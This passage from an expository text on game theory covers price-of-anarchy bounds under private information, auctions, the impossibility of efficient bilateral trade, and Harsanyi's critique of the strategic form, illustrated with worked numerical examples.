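The proof uses the equilibrium condition only once for each player, and the smoothness inequality holds for all outcomes, not just equilibria. The same bound therefore holds on average in mixed equilibria, where players choose at random, and in correlated equilibria, where a mediator coordinates them.

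Valid utility games, in which each player receives at least their marginal contribution to a monotone submodular welfare function $f$, are (1, 1)-smooth. A player who switches to $a^*_i$ receives at least what this action adds to the other players' actions. By submodularity, that is at least what it would add to the larger set containing $a$ and $a^*_1, \dots, a^*_{i-1}$. Summed over the players, these additions total $f(a \cup a^*) - f(a)$, which is at least $W(a^*) - W(a)$ because $f$ is monotone. Every equilibrium therefore achieves at least half of the optimum, as Adrian Vetta first proved in 2002.

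A small example shows that the bound is tight. Cooking and gardening are worth 1 each, and each needs one volunteer. One volunteer can do either job, the other can only cook or stay at home, and each receives their marginal contribution to welfare. It is an equilibrium for the flexible volunteer to cook and the other to stay at home, because the flexible volunteer would gain nothing by switching to gardening and the other would add nothing by cooking too. Welfare is then 1, but the maximum is 2.

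Smoothness does not always give the best bound. Suppose that two people with no private signals get 1 each if their flags match and 0 otherwise. If both lower their flags, a person who deviates alone to the optimum "both raise" gets 0. The best parameters are $\lambda = \mu = 1/2$, which guarantee only 1/3 of the optimal welfare, though the worst equilibrium achieves 1/2. *Bayesian Games and the Smoothness Framework* (Syrgkanis, 2012) allows deviations other than the optimal actions. If both people deviate to a coin toss, the smoothness inequality holds with $\lambda = 1/2$ and $\mu = 0$, which gives the correct bound of 1/2.

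When players minimize costs, the inequality is reversed. The deviations must cost at most $\lambda\, C(a^*) + \mu\, C(a)$ in total, and an equilibrium then costs at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ times the optimum. Roughgarden considers drivers who choose routes through a road network where the delay on each road is a linear function of the number of cars on it. These games are smooth with $\lambda = 5/3$ and $\mu = 1/3$, so total travel time in equilibrium is at most 5/2 times the minimum.

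### Comparing an equilibrium with the best strategy profile

One way to extend these bounds to private information is to use Harsanyi's strategic form. Suppose that for every combination of types, the game in which everyone knows the types is smooth with the same $\lambda$ and $\mu$. For any two strategy profiles $s$ and $s^*$, the inequality then holds between the actions $s(t)$ and $s^*(t)$ for every $t$. It is linear in payoffs, so it also holds on average:

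$$\sum_i U_i(s^*_i, s_{-i}) \ \ge\ \lambda\, W(s^*) - \mu\, W(s).$$

The strategic form is therefore smooth with the same parameters. By Harsanyi's theorem, every Bayes–Nash equilibrium achieves at least $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ of the welfare of the best strategy profile.

Types may be correlated, and a player's payoff may depend on the other players' types. For valid utility games, Fujii proves a bound of 1/2, which holds even if a mediator who knows every player's type recommends actions. A player can always ignore the recommendation and follow their own part of the best strategy profile.

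A comparison with the full-information optimum must also account for the loss from private types. With independent types, the best strategy profile in a valid utility game achieves at least $1 - 1/e$ of that optimum. Every equilibrium achieves at least half the welfare of the best profile, and therefore at least $(1 - 1/e)/2$, about 0.316, of the optimum. For Bayes–Nash equilibria, comparing directly with the optimum gives a better bound.

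### Comparing an equilibrium with the full-information optimum

In the direct comparison, a player would deviate to the optimal action for the actual types, but the player does not know the other players' types. Roughgarden (2014), in *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information*, and Syrgkanis independently solved this problem by having the player draw types for the others from the prior and play the optimal action for the resulting type profile. The proof that the best strategy profile achieves $1 - 1/e$ uses the same sampling as a strategy for imitating the optimum. Here the sampling only defines a possible deviation, which no player has to carry out.

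Let $o(t)$ be the optimal actions for types $t$, and write $u_i(a; t_i)$ for the payoff, which for now depends on the other players' actions but not on their types. In an equilibrium $s$, the deviation does not pay, so

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[u_i(s(t);\, t_i)\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{t,w}\big[u_i\big(o_i(t_i, w_{-i}),\, s_{-i}(t_{-i});\, t_i\big)\big],$$

where $w_{-i}$ are the imaginary types. If types are independent, $(t_i, w_{-i})$ is an ordinary draw from the prior that has nothing to do with the other players' real types. We can therefore rename it $w$, and the right-hand side becomes

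$$\mathbb{E}_{t,w}\big[u_i\big(o_i(w),\, s_{-i}(t_{-i});\, w_i\big)\big].$$

Now every player deviates to their part of the same optimum $o(w)$, and the others play the same actions $s(t)$. Summing over the players and applying smoothness for the types $w$ gives at least

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_w\big[W(o(w);\, w)\big] - \mu\, \mathbb{E}_{t,w}\big[W(s(t);\, w)\big].$$

The first expectation is the full-information optimum. In the second, the players have types $w$ but take the actions planned for types $t$. The equilibrium condition also implies that a player of type $w_i$ cannot gain by acting as type $t_i$, so if welfare is the sum of the payoffs, the second expectation is at most $W(s)$. Therefore $W(s)$ is at least $\lambda$ times the full-information optimum minus $\mu W(s)$, and the bound $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ follows as before.

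With correlated types, the renaming fails. A player could still draw the imaginary types conditional on their own type, so that the combination has the right distribution. But the other players' real types, and hence their actions, would also be related to the player's own type, in a way that differs from player to player. The smoothness inequality requires all the deviations to start from the same actions $s(t)$, which would no longer be independent of $w$.

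In a valid utility game, a player's type may determine which actions are possible, so a volunteer who cannot garden cannot pretend to be one who can. Fujii's proof does not need players to pretend to have other types, because a single welfare function assigns the same value to the actions $s(t)$ whatever the types are. With independent types, every Bayes–Nash equilibrium of a valid utility game therefore achieves at least half of the full-information optimum. No higher bound is possible, because some games without private information, such as the one with the two volunteers, already have an equilibrium that achieves only half of the optimum.

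The loss in a particular game can be much smaller than the theorem allows. In the earlier example, two volunteers can each garden with probability 1/2, and the kitchen is worth 3 and the garden 2. In their worst equilibrium, a volunteer who can garden does so with probability 0.8. Each volunteer is therefore in the garden with probability 0.4, so gardening earns the other 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and cooking earns 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Expected welfare is 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.84 = 3.8, which is 84% of the full-information optimum of 4.5. The theorem guarantees only 2.25. This bound is loose because the deviations earn 2.4 in total, while the smoothness inequality gives a lower bound of only 4.5 − 3.8 = 0.7 on that total.

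Syrgkanis also treats games with type-dependent actions, using a stronger condition called universal smoothness. This condition must hold even when the deviating players' types and the other players' types come from different type profiles. It applies to routing games in which drivers' vehicles put different loads on the roads. If delays are linear and everyone knows the loads, the total cost of an equilibrium is at most about 2.618 times the optimum. The same bound holds when each driver knows only their own load, if the loads are independent.

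### Mediators who make things worse

A mediator can lead players to a good or a bad equilibrium. In valid utility games with independent types, Fujii showed that welfare cannot fall below half of the full-information optimum if the mediator does not know the types or has to ask for them. Welfare can be lower if the mediator knows the types.

Suppose that there are 1,000 tasks worth 1 each and 1,000 volunteers: 500 juniors, who can each do only one randomly chosen task, and 500 seniors, who can each do any one task. If seniors and juniors do the same task, the seniors share its value and the juniors get nothing. The juniors cover about 394 tasks, because some of them have the same task. With full information, the seniors would do 500 of the remaining tasks, for a total of about 894.

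A malicious mediator secretly pairs each senior with a junior and recommends the junior's task. If the seniors obey, only the 394 tasks get done. A senior who obeys expects to earn about 0.79, after sharing with any other seniors at the same task. Seniors learn nothing from their recommendations about where the other seniors are, so every other task offers the same expected share. No senior gains by disobeying, and welfare is about 44% of the optimum.

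The scheme depends on the mediator knowing the juniors' tasks. If the mediator had to ask, a junior could name the wrong task, and the mediator would send the paired senior to that task.

With a mediator who knows the types, the worst ratio in valid utility games with independent types lies between 0.316, the bound from the strategic form, and 0.441. The direct comparison does not apply, because the mediator's recommendations to others may depend on a player's own type. Fujii leaves open whether such a mediator can also lower welfare below half the optimum in basic utility games, where players receive exactly their marginal contributions.

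### First-price auctions

In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid. This payment only moves money to the seller, so welfare is the winner's value for the item. *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* (2013) proves that if all bidders know one another's values, the bidder with the highest value wins in every equilibrium, even if bidders randomise. The price of anarchy is then 1.

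In a first-price auction with private values, the bidder with the lower value may win. *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient* (Jin and Lu, 2022) gives an example in which everybody knows that one bidder's value is 1, while the rival's private value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, the first bidder bids randomly between 1/2 and 3/4, hoping to win at a low price if the rival's value is low. A rival whose value is 3/4 bids 2/3 and wins about 55% of the time. Average welfare in this equilibrium is about 3.7% below the optimum.

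For most value distributions, the equilibrium bids have no known formula, so bounds on welfare have to come from what bidders could earn by deviating. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) gives a short proof that every equilibrium achieves at least half of the optimal welfare. Let $p$ be the highest bid, and suppose that a bidder with value $v$ deviates to bidding $v/2$. If this bid wins, it earns $v/2$. If it loses, it earns 0, and some other bid was at least $v/2$, so $v/2 - p$ is at most 0. In both cases the deviation earns at least $v/2 - p$ and never less than 0.

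We apply the first bound to the bidder with the highest value and the second to every other bidder. In equilibrium, the bidders' expected payoffs then add up to at least half the expected highest value, minus the full expected price. Adding the price, which goes to the seller, shows that expected welfare is at least half the full-information optimum.

Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, improve this to $1 - 1/e$, about 0.632, with a random deviation. The bidder chooses a bid $x$ between 0 and $(1 - 1/e)v$ with probability density $1/(v - x)$. Winning with the bid $x$ earns $v - x$, so low winning bids are more profitable but also less likely, and the two effects cancel. Against a highest rival bid of $p$, the expected payoff is

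$$\int_p^{(1-1/e)v} (v - x)\, \frac{1}{v - x}\, dx \ =\ \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right) v - p,$$

and the rest of the proof is the same. Syrgkanis and Tardos also proved the $1 - 1/e$ bound for many items sold in separate first-price auctions at the same time, provided that values are independent and the items do not complement one another, as a left and a right shoe do.

For a single item and independent values, a later proof raised the lower bound to 0.743, while the worst known example had a ratio of 0.869. Jin and Lu then proved that the exact price of anarchy is $1 - 1/e^2$, about 0.865.

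Their proof starts from the bid distributions, which determine both the bidders' values and their strategies, and does not use smoothness. It changes any given auction step by step into one that is at least as inefficient, ending with a bidder whose value is always 1 and a large number of weak rivals. Each rival has a negligible chance of winning, but the highest of their values varies between 0 and about 0.73. The strong bidder bids low enough to lose to one of them fairly often.

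Jin and Lu showed that the price of stability has the same value as the price of anarchy, so in the worst auctions choosing among equilibria does not help. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) still describes both bounds as tight.

### Correlated types

Roughgarden notes that no general extension theorem holds for correlated types. In valid utility games, every equilibrium still achieves at least half the welfare of the best strategy profile, but that profile's welfare may be low. In Fujii's game with 100 players and lists of ten numbers, no equilibrium achieves more than about 19% of the full-information optimum. In general, the worst equilibrium with $n$ players achieves at least about $0.14/\sqrt{n}$ of the optimum, and in some games no equilibrium achieves more than $2/\sqrt{n}$ of it.

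Correlation between bidders' values also greatly lowers the welfare guarantee when a seller offers several goods at once in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. These auctions have very bad equilibria unless we rule out bids above a bidder's value. With one good and two bidders who value it at 1 and 0, it is an equilibrium for the first to bid 0 and the second to bid 1. The second wins and pays nothing, and the first could win only by paying 1, the good's full value to them. If nobody overbids and additional goods are worth less to bidders who already have others, Roughgarden reports that the price of anarchy is exactly 1/2 for independent values but falls towards zero as a power of the number of goods for correlated values.

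In first-price auctions for a single good, the deviations to half the value and to the random bid depend only on the bidder's own value, just as the coin toss in the flag example does not depend on the other person's signal. Because the proofs never use independence, the bound of $1 - 1/e$ also holds for correlated values, and Jin and Lu report that it is tight in that case. Search engines sell advertising slots in an auction where each advertiser pays the next-highest bid per click. According to Roughgarden, every equilibrium of this auction without overbidding achieves at least 0.342 of the optimum for any joint distribution of values.

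The table compares the lowest ratios of equilibrium welfare to the full-information optimum.

| | Types known to all | Private, independent | Private, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Valid utility games with $n$ players | 1/2 | 1/2 | of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| First-price auction, one good | 1 | 0.865 | 0.632 |
| Second-price auctions, several goods, no overbidding | 1/2 | 1/2 | tends to 0 as the number of goods grows |

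## Counterexamples from trade between parties with opposed interests

In teams, and in games where players receive their marginal contributions, the welfare-maximizing strategy profile is an equilibrium. In trade it often is not, because a higher price benefits the seller at the buyer's expense. Suppose the owner of a piano values it at $c$ and a buyer values it at $v$, where $c$ and $v$ are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each person knows only their own value. The buyer names a bid and the seller an ask at the same time. If the bid is at least the ask, the piano is sold at the price halfway between them. The price only transfers money from buyer to seller, so welfare is $v - c$ if the piano is sold and 0 otherwise.

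If both name their true numbers, the piano changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more, which is what somebody who knew both numbers would arrange. The difference $x = v - c$ has density $1 - x$ for positive $x$, so the expected gain is

$$\int_0^1 x(1-x)\,dx = \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

Honest naming therefore reaches the full-information optimum, so it is a best strategy profile and the strategy representability gap is 1. Unlike in the flag example, private information causes no welfare loss here if people use it honestly, so any loss in equilibrium comes from incentives.

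### The equilibrium with linear bids

Naming one's true value is not an equilibrium. Against an honest seller, a bid of $b$ leads to a sale with probability $b$. The average ask in those sales is $b/2$, so the average price is $3b/4$, and the buyer's expected profit is $b(v - 3b/4)$. Lecture notes from the University of Oslo show that the best bid is $2v/3$. A buyer who values the piano at 0.9 should bid 0.6, for an expected profit of 0.27, compared with about 0.20 from an honest bid. With the lower bid, the buyer loses the piano when the seller's cost is between 0.6 and 0.9, but pays less in every other sale. The seller has the same reason to ask for more than the true cost.

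Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied this game in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). To find an equilibrium, suppose that the seller's asks are evenly spread upwards from some lowest ask $L$, and the buyer's bids evenly spread downwards from some highest bid $H$. A bid of $b$ then meets a lower ask with a probability proportional to $b - L$, at an average price of $(3b + L)/4$. The buyer maximizes

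$$(b - L)\left(v - \frac{3b + L}{4}\right),$$

which gives $b = 2v/3 + L/3$. By the same reasoning the seller asks $2c/3 + H/3$. The highest bid comes from a buyer with value 1, so $H = 2/3 + L/3$. The lowest ask comes from a seller with cost 0, so $L = H/3$. These equations give $H = 3/4$ and $L = 1/4$, and the equilibrium is

$$\text{bid} = \tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{1}{12}, \qquad \text{ask} = \tfrac{2}{3}c + \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

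The bid reaches the ask only if $v$ exceeds $c$ by at least 1/4. With a value of 0.9 and a cost of 0.7, for example, the bid is about 0.68 and the ask about 0.72, and the two people forgo a gain of 0.2. The expected gain falls to

$$\int_{1/4}^1 x(1-x)\,dx = \tfrac{9}{64},$$

which is 27/32 of the optimum, or about 84%. Seven out of every sixteen worthwhile sales fail, but they are the ones with the least to gain.

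The game has other equilibria. In one, the buyer bids 1/2 when the piano is worth at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise, while the seller asks 1/2 when the cost is at most 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Any sale is then at a price of 1/2, and the expected gain is 1/8, three quarters of the optimum. In another, the buyer always bids 0 and the seller always asks 1. This is an equilibrium because neither can get a profitable sale by changing strategy alone. The piano is never sold, so the price of anarchy is 0.

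### Efficiency when the types are known

If the buyer and seller both knew that the buyer's value was 0.9 and the seller's cost was 0.7, they could both name 0.8. A lower bid or a higher ask would lose the sale, and a higher bid or a lower ask would only worsen the price for the person who named it. A price between the two works whenever the value exceeds the cost. When it does not, the buyer can bid the value and the seller can ask the cost, and neither gains or loses. So for every pair of types, the game with known types has an efficient equilibrium.

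As in the example of the courier and the two depots, efficiency with known types does not carry over to the strategic form. The halfway price depends on both the buyer's value and the seller's cost, but the buyer's plan can use only the value. Harsanyi's equivalence does not by itself provide an efficient equilibrium.

*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson's Nobel lecture (2007), gives a finite example. An object is worth 0 or 80 to its owner and 20 or 100 to a buyer, and all four combinations are equally likely. Both report their values to a mediator, who orders a sale at the price halfway between the two reports if the buyer's is higher. If both are honest, every worthwhile sale takes place and the expected gain from trade is 35.

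A seller with a cost of 80 can never gain by claiming 0, and a buyer with a value of 20 can never gain by claiming 100, so each person need only consider being honest or always making the claim that gives the better price. Each cell gives the seller's expected payoff, then the buyer's.

| | Buyer honest | Buyer always claims 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller honest** | 17.5, 17.5 | 5, 25 |
| **Seller always claims 80** | 25, 5 | 0, 0 |

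The total is highest when both people are honest, but either can then gain 7.5 by switching to exaggeration. Myerson checks this for each type and finds that a seller whose cost is 0 expects 30 from honesty and 45 from claiming 80. In two of the three equilibria, one person is honest, the other is not, and the total is 30. In the third, each person exaggerates with probability 0.6 when they have a reason to, and the total is 20. The price of stability is thus 6/7 and the price of anarchy is 4/7.

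### Every possible way of trading

Splitting the difference may be a poor rule. The two people could instead haggle for a week, take turns making offers, or hire a broker, and there are too many such games to solve one by one. The revelation principle, which several economists found independently in the late 1970s, makes this unnecessary. For any equilibrium of any game, there is another game in which the players privately report their types to a mediator, reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and the outcomes are the same.

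The mediator asks each person for their type, works out what the reported types would have done in the original equilibrium, and carries out the result. Anyone who could gain by lying to the mediator could also have gained in the original game by acting as the type they falsely reported, which contradicts the assumption that the original plans formed an equilibrium. In the piano example, the mediator who reproduces the linear equilibrium orders a sale if the reported value exceeds the reported cost by at least 1/4, at a price of $(v + c + 1/2)/3$. This rule already includes the shading both people would have done in the original game, so neither gains by misreporting.

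To prove that no trading game has an efficient equilibrium, it is therefore enough to consider games of honest reporting. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, did this for one buyer and one seller under the following assumptions:

- The value and the cost are independent, and each has a positive, continuous probability density on an interval. The two intervals overlap.
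- Both people care only about expected profit, in which money counts one for one.
- The buyer's payment goes to the seller, and no outsider adds money.
- Participation is voluntary. Each person, knowing their own type, expects at least as much from the game as from staying away.

Under these assumptions, no game has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more.

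The proof adds up the profits that the buyer and seller must expect if they are to report their values honestly. Let $U(v)$ be the expected profit of a buyer with value $v$, and $P(v)$ the probability that this buyer gets the piano. A buyer with the slightly higher value $v + h$ could pretend to have value $v$ and expect a profit of $U(v) + h\,P(v)$, so the expected profit from reporting honestly must be at least that much. Together with the same argument in the other direction, this shows that $U$ rises at exactly the rate $P(v)$.

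In an efficient mechanism with uniform types, a buyer with value $v$ gets the piano whenever the seller's cost is below $v$, so the probability of trade is $P(v) = v$. Since even a buyer with value 0 must not lose by taking part, the buyer's expected gain $U(v)$ is at least $v^2/2$, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. The corresponding minimum for sellers is $(1-c)^2/2$, which also averages 1/6. Together the two must receive at least 1/3 on average, but trade creates only 1/6, so each would have to receive the entire gain.

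An outsider would have to contribute the missing 1/6. For other distributions the required subsidy is

$$\int \big(1 - F_B(t)\big)\, F_S(t)\, dt,$$

where $F_B$ and $F_S$ are the cumulative distributions of the value and the cost, and the integral runs over the overlap of the two intervals. It is positive whenever the intervals overlap, which proves the theorem.

The same accounting identifies the best equilibrium possible in any voluntary trading game without a subsidy. For uniform types, the two people's minimum profits add up to no more than the gain from trade only if value exceeds cost by at least 1/2 on average among the sales that happen. With efficient trade this average is 1/3. Giving up the sales with the smallest gains raises the average while losing the least total gain, and the average reaches 1/2 when the piano changes hands only if $v - c \ge 1/4$. The linear equilibrium has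 this trading rule, so no equilibrium of any such game has an expected gain from trade above 9/64. The price of stability of the price-naming game is therefore 27/32.

The price of stability is the product of two ratios. The first, the strategy representability gap, measures what the players lose through missing information. The second compares the best equilibrium with the best strategy profile and measures what the players lose through incentives. The product is 3/4 × 1 for the flags and 1 × 27/32 for the piano. The two business partners also lose only through incentives, but they would do so even if they knew each other's costs. The buyer and the seller lose only because their numbers are private and their interests conflict. They would lose nothing if they knew each other's numbers, or if they shared the total gain as a team.

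### When the loss disappears and how large it can be

Each assumption of the theorem matters. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example without a continuous density, in which the seller's cost is 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is 0 or 3, each with probability 1/2. A fixed price of 2 is efficient, because the only worthwhile sale is between the seller with cost 1 and the buyer with value 3, and both accept that price. If every cost between 1 and 4 and every value between 0 and 3 had even a small positive density, no mechanism would be efficient. Efficiency is not always possible with two types per person either. In Myerson's example, the seller's value is 0 or 80 and the buyer's is 20 or 100. The best possible mechanism sometimes blocks a sale that would gain 20, and achieves expected gains of 33.3 out of a possible 35.

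It also matters that the value and cost are independent. If the value always exceeded the cost by exactly 0.1, the buyer and seller could each work out the other's number from their own and trade at a price in between.

Whether trade is efficient can also depend on who owns the object at the start, because ownership determines what each person can refuse to give up. Myerson reverses the roles in his example, so that the object belongs to the person who values it at 20 or 100. The mediator then proposes a price of 50. The owner accepts if the object is worth 20 to them, the other person accepts if it is worth 80 to them, and the object always ends up with whoever values it most. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that without transaction costs, free trade leads to an efficient allocation whoever owns what at first. Myerson regards private information as one source of transaction costs.

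Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that, for any independent distributions of a nonnegative value and cost with a finite expected gain, some voluntary mechanism without an outside subsidy achieves at least half of the full-information gain. Before this, the worst-case ratio was known only to lie between 0.317 and 0.736. No guarantee higher than 1/2 is possible. In the examples where the ratio approaches 1/2, the lowest cost and the highest value each have positive probability, and the best mechanism loses the gains from trade between all intermediate types.

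Losses are smaller when the distributions are less extreme. *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2026) proves that the best mechanism always achieves at least 8/9 of full efficiency if both people have only two possible types, and at least 4/5 if only one of them does. It also shows that these guarantees still hold in markets with many buyers and sellers, despite competition between possible trades. Larger markets can do much better. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a series of papers proving that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow.

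These bounds apply to the best mechanism, which depends on the distributions and may be complicated. Sometimes a fixed price does nearly as well. McAfee (2007) showed in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that if the median cost is below the median value, some fixed price achieves at least half of the full-information gain.

### Payments that make honesty an equilibrium

Four years before the theorem of Myerson and Satterthwaite, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979), had found payments that make efficient decisions an equilibrium with private types and a balanced budget. Their result covers any number of players and any decision, such as whether to build a bridge. Players report their types, and a central agency takes the decision $d(t)$ that is best for the reported types. Let $u_j$ be player $j$'s payoff from the decision, before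 payments. Each report earns a reward equal to the payoff that the other players can expect, given that report:

$$g_i(t_i) = \sum_{t_{-i}} p(t_{-i}) \sum_{j \ne i} u_j\big(d(t);\, t_j\big).$$

The other $n - 1$ players pay this reward in equal shares, so player $i$ receives in total

$$g_i(t_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} g_j(t_j).$$

The players fund each other's rewards, so the budget balances. If the others report honestly, a player's expected payoff is expected total welfare minus their share of the others' rewards, which does not depend on their own report. The player therefore wants the decision that maximizes welfare, and gets it by reporting honestly.

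Chatterjee, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1978), in *Paying the Expected Externality for a Price Quote Achieves Bargaining Efficiency*, applied the same idea to one buyer and one seller who name prices. A higher bid benefits the seller, and the buyer ignores this benefit. So the seller pays the buyer a reward for bidding high, and the buyer pays the seller a reward for asking little, whether or not they trade. In the piano example the rewards are $b^2/4$ for a bid $b$ and $(1-s)^2/4$ for an ask $s$. The buyer's expected profit from the sale and the reward is then

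$$b\left(v - \tfrac{3}{4}b\right) + \tfrac{1}{4}b^2 = bv - \tfrac{1}{2}b^2,$$

which is highest at $b = v$. The seller also does best by naming the true cost, and the expected gain is the full 1/6.

The scheme gives up voluntary participation. After paying the seller's average reward of 1/12, a buyer with value $v$ expects $v^2/2 - 1/12$. This is negative for values below about 0.41, and by symmetry a seller with a cost above about 0.59 also expects to lose. Both expect to profit in only about 35% of cases. If they could walk away after learning their own value or cost, many would, and by the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem no change to the payments could keep everybody in while preserving efficiency.

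But if they sign the contract before they know their numbers, each expects 1/12, or about 0.083, compared with about 0.070 in the linear equilibrium, so both would sign. A manufacturer and a supplier might do this when they agree on terms for next year's deliveries before either knows what costs or demand will be. The contract works only if a court or some other authority will enforce it when one of them learns that it has become a bad deal.

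The payments also require more knowledge than splitting the difference does. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet derive them for independent types, but prove that a weaker condition on beliefs is enough when there are finitely many types. Under these payments, honesty is a best reply only if the other players are honest. Payments that make honesty best whatever the others do generally leave the agency with a surplus or a deficit.

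Whoever sets the rewards must also know the distributions. Suppose the seller's cost is actually uniform between 0 and 2, but the contract still promises the buyer $b^2/4$. If the seller is honest, the buyer's expected profit from the sale and the reward is $bv/2 - b^2/8$, so the best bid is $2v$, twice the buyer's true value.

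## Harsanyi's bargaining counterexample and the stage at which welfare is judged

A buyer and a seller who have not yet learned their own types may both sign a contract that one of them would refuse after learning them. In the strategic form, all players are in the earlier position, because they choose complete plans before the lottery over types. Harsanyi's theorem shows that this does no harm in the search for equilibria. But in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II*, Harsanyi used a numerical bargaining example to argue that the strategic form, which he called the normal form, is often a "highly unsatisfactory representation" of a Bayesian game.

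### Dividing a hundred dollars

In Harsanyi's example, two players, each with two possible types, make payoff demands, and a player's net payoff can differ from their gross payoff. A similar game with simple numbers shows the difficulty. Two people can share $100 if they agree on how to divide it, and otherwise get nothing. One of them is in debt and must pay half of their share to a creditor outside the game. Each is equally likely to be the debtor. Each person's type is whether they are the debtor, so someone who learns their own type also knows the other's.

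For bargaining between people who know each other's payoffs, John Nash proposed in 1950 that they would choose the division with the largest product of gains, measured from what each gets without an agreement. If the debtor's share is $g$, the product is

$$\frac{g}{2}\,(100 - g),$$

which is largest at $g = 50$. Two people who sit down to bargain, knowing who is in debt, therefore split the money evenly. The debtor keeps 25 and the other person 50.

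Now apply the same solution to the strategic form. An agreement has to name the debtor's share in both cases, $g_1$ if the first person is in debt and $g_2$ if the second is. Before either knows, their expected payoffs are

$$U_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{g_1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - g_2), \qquad U_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - g_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{g_2}{2}.$$

These add up to $100 - (g_1 + g_2)/4$, so their sum is at most 100 and their product at most 50 × 50. The two people reach that product only if $g_1 = g_2 = 0$. Nash's solution now gives the whole $100 to whoever is not in debt.

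That deal would be sensible to make in advance, because no money would go to the creditor and each person would expect 50 instead of 37.5. When they bargain, however, the debtor knows that the deal pays them nothing, the same as walking away. They have no reason to accept it when holding out for half of the money could bring them 25.

Both divisions are equilibria of the game in which each person writes down a demand and receives it if the demands total at most $100. If the debtor demands 0 and the other person 100, a higher demand from the debtor only prevents agreement. If both always demand 50, a higher demand also prevents agreement, and a lower one reduces the demander's own share. Harsanyi's theorem therefore holds here, and the strategic form is misleading only when used to choose between the equilibria. The first equilibrium has welfare 100, the full-information optimum, so the price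 of stability is 1. But two people who bargain after they know their types would probably settle on the even split, with welfare 75.

### Delayed and immediate commitment

Harsanyi traced the problem to when players can commit themselves. In a Bayesian game they know their types before they can commit to anything, which he called "delayed commitment". The strategic form always describes a game with "immediate commitment", in which players can commit themselves before the lottery assigns their types.

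John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had held that players can safely consider only the normal form when they choose strategies. Harsanyi called this the Normalization Principle and accepted it for finding a best reply to given strategies. For Bayesian games in general, he replaced it with a weaker postulate, that the semi-normal form contains enough information to define the solution. The semi-normal form keeps the types, the prior and each type's own expected payoff. The two forms contain the following payoffs for the hundred dollars.

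| Division | Strategic form: each person | Semi-normal form: debtor | Semi-normal form: other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 37.5 | 25 | 50 |
| All to the person without debt | 50 | 0 | 100 |

The last two columns show why the debtor refuses the second division, even though the second column alone suggests that both people would prefer it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's principle is right for questions about which profiles are equilibria, whether one exists, and how much welfare it yields on average. It is also right for bargaining if the players can make binding agreements before they learn their types. Harsanyi's objection applies when they can make agreements only after learning their types and the analyst uses a theory that selects an agreement by comparing payoffs.

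A defender of the normal form could reply that the analyst has left moves out of the game. If the rules include every offer, refusal and threat as a move that players make after learning their types, the strategic form of this larger game has exactly the right equilibria. But the larger game usually has many equilibria, and choosing among them raises Harsanyi's problem again.

### Plans that are dominated in one form only

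Dominance arguments can also depend on the form of the game. A plan is strictly dominated if another plan gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do, and analysts often simplify a game by deleting such plans.

Suppose a visitor hopes to meet a friend, who will be either at the beach or at the museum. Finding the friend is worth 3, missing the friend is worth 0, and staying home to wait for the friend's call is worth 2 wherever the friend is. Before deciding, the visitor privately sees the result of a fair coin toss that is unrelated to the friend.

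The plan "beach after heads, museum after tails" finds the friend half of the time, so it is worth 1.5 wherever the friend goes. Staying at home whatever the coin shows is worth 2, so the plan is strictly dominated in the strategic form. The type-agent form treats the visitor who saw heads and the visitor who saw tails as separate players, and neither part of the plan is strictly dominated there. Going to the beach is best for the first player if she is sure the friend is at the beach, and going to the museum is best for the second if she is sure the friend is at the museum. Both parts survive because dominance does not require the two players to have the same belief about the friend.

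In equilibrium, both types respond to the same strategy of the friend. The beach beats staying at home only if the friend is there with probability above 2/3, and the museum does only if that probability is below 1/3, so no equilibrium in either form contains the plan that sends one type to the beach and the other to the museum. Deleting strictly dominated plans in the strategic form always removes at least as much as deleting strictly dominated actions type by type, because any plan that gives a strictly dominated action to a type with positive probability is itself strictly dominated.

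### Ex ante, interim and ex post efficiency

The stage at which welfare is judged also matters when nobody bargains. Two neighbours each own a field, and exactly one of the fields, equally likely to be either, will bear a crop worth 10. Harvesting it takes both neighbours. Under arrangement A, the owner of that field keeps the whole crop. Under arrangement B, they share it equally, but dividing it costs 2, so each gets 4. Each neighbour thus has two equally likely types, which receive 10 and 0 under A and 4 each under B.

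If each neighbour names an arrangement, and the crop rots unless they name the same one, then both always naming A is an equilibrium, and so is both always naming B. Each neighbour expects 5 under A and 4 under B, so A is the best equilibrium, and in spring, before they know their luck, both would choose it. At harvest the unlucky neighbour would prefer B. They cannot both plan on A when lucky and B when unlucky, because exactly one of them is lucky and they have to name the same arrangement. The "welfare-optimal equilibrium" of a strategic form is therefore optimal before the players know their types, and some types may prefer another.

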